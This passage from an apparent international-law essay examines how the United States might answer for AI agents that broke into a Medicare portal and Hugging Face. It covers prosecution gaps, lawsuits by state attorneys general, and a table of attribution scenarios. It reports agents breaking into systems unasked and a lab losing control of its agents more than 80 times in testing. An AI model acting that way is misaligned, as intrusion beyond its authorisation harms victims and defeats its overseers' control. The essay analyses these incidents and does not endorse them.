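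President Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 4 requires the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of the act against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. Washington could cite this as proof that it opposes such intrusions, but the order creates no new crime and doesn't require charges in any particular case. A foreign official who suspects government involvement could quote the order's opening section, in which the president promises to work closely with the AI industry to confront threats to the country.

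OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal 17 days after the order. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over that intrusion or the one at Hugging Face by 13 October. A foreign government could see the lack of charges as protection.

The law on intent offers a more innocent explanation for a home state's decision not to prosecute. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that he would not pursue charges under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, disagreed, arguing that a company can plead ignorance only the first time its AI agents gain unauthorised access.

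Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a different route, through a provision on recklessly causing damage. A company might have been reckless if it turned off a model's safeguards and left the model a path to the internet. However, the provision still requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, and recklessness covers only the damage. They also cite the conviction of a man whose program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But he released a program that he had written to spread, whereas OpenAI's staff expected their models to stay inside a test. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the statute to operators of AI agents, which suggests that they also see a gap.

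State attorneys general have done more in public than federal prosecutors. In a 3 August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records on the Hugging Face intrusion and any earlier ones. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could do so safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

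California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it includes attacks on foreign government databases among the harms. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

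Under the law of state responsibility, California's attorney general is an organ of the United States, just as a federal prosecutor is. Washington could therefore cite California's lawsuit as American action against the lab. The suit is good evidence that the lab doesn't enjoy general protection, particularly since officials of both main parties have pursued the company. It is weaker evidence of what the White House wants, because state attorneys general don't answer to the president and are mainly protecting people in their own states. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists remedies that include fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits, but none specifically for foreign victims. Still, Xinhua is China's state news agency and reported the suit at length, so officials in Beijing can't easily claim they were unaware of it.

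The lawsuit also shows a limit on what Washington could share with a foreign government, since American investigators can't pass on records that a company withholds from them. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public.

Federal authorities may be doing more than they have announced. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, which declined to comment in July. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions autumn reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, was stepping up its own inquiry. A secret investigation may lead to charges later, but until then it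 does little to convince a foreign ministry that the home state is acting.

### Silence after notice

The United States said in 2021 that it must act once the victim state has notified it of ongoing harmful activity. If it did nothing, the break-in still wouldn't become an American act, but the American denial would be harder to believe, because a government that had approved the break-in would also avoid questioning the engineers.

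Washington may have innocent reasons for not bringing charges, such as a statute that doesn't cover the case or a prosecutor with too many cases. The victim state can't tell which reason applies, so Washington should explain. Saying that it found no evidence anyone intended the intrusion, and sharing the logs, would be a much better answer than silence. It would also help to offer something that doesn't depend on criminal intent, such as an order restricting the agent or pressure on the lab to pay for repairs.

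The table applies these rules to the main variants of the base case. Prosecution and retorsion are available in nearly all of them, so the third column mainly lists the further responses each variant allows. That column assumes the victim state treats sovereignty as a binding rule.

| Variant | Whose act? | Lawful responses | Best American rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the government | The lab's | Prosecution, requests for evidence, retorsion | Charge the engineers and share the logs |
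| An official asks for the deletion | The United States' | Countermeasures, after a demand for amends | Show that the request was for something lawful; otherwise make amends |
| An official passes on only the address | Probably the lab's | Countermeasures only for a proven breach of due diligence | Release a record of what the official said |
| A cabinet member praises the finished break-in | The lab's | No additional response | Withdraw the praise and investigate |
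| The president adopts it as an American act | The United States' | Countermeasures, after a demand for amends | Dispute the breach, since attribution is lost |
| The lab hits the wrong server during an approved operation | Probably the United States' | Claim for compensation, then countermeasures if Washington refuses | Give notice at once and pay for the damage |
| The FBI hears the plan and does nothing | The lab's, but the inaction is American | Countermeasures if the harm is serious and due diligence binds | Show that the FBI couldn't have foreseen serious harm |
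| The lab's agent breaks in unasked | The lab's | Regulation and fines; necessity in an emergency | Share the original request and have the lab stop the agent |
| A US department's own agent breaks in | The United States' | Countermeasures, after a demand for amends | Admit it, explain it and repair the damage |
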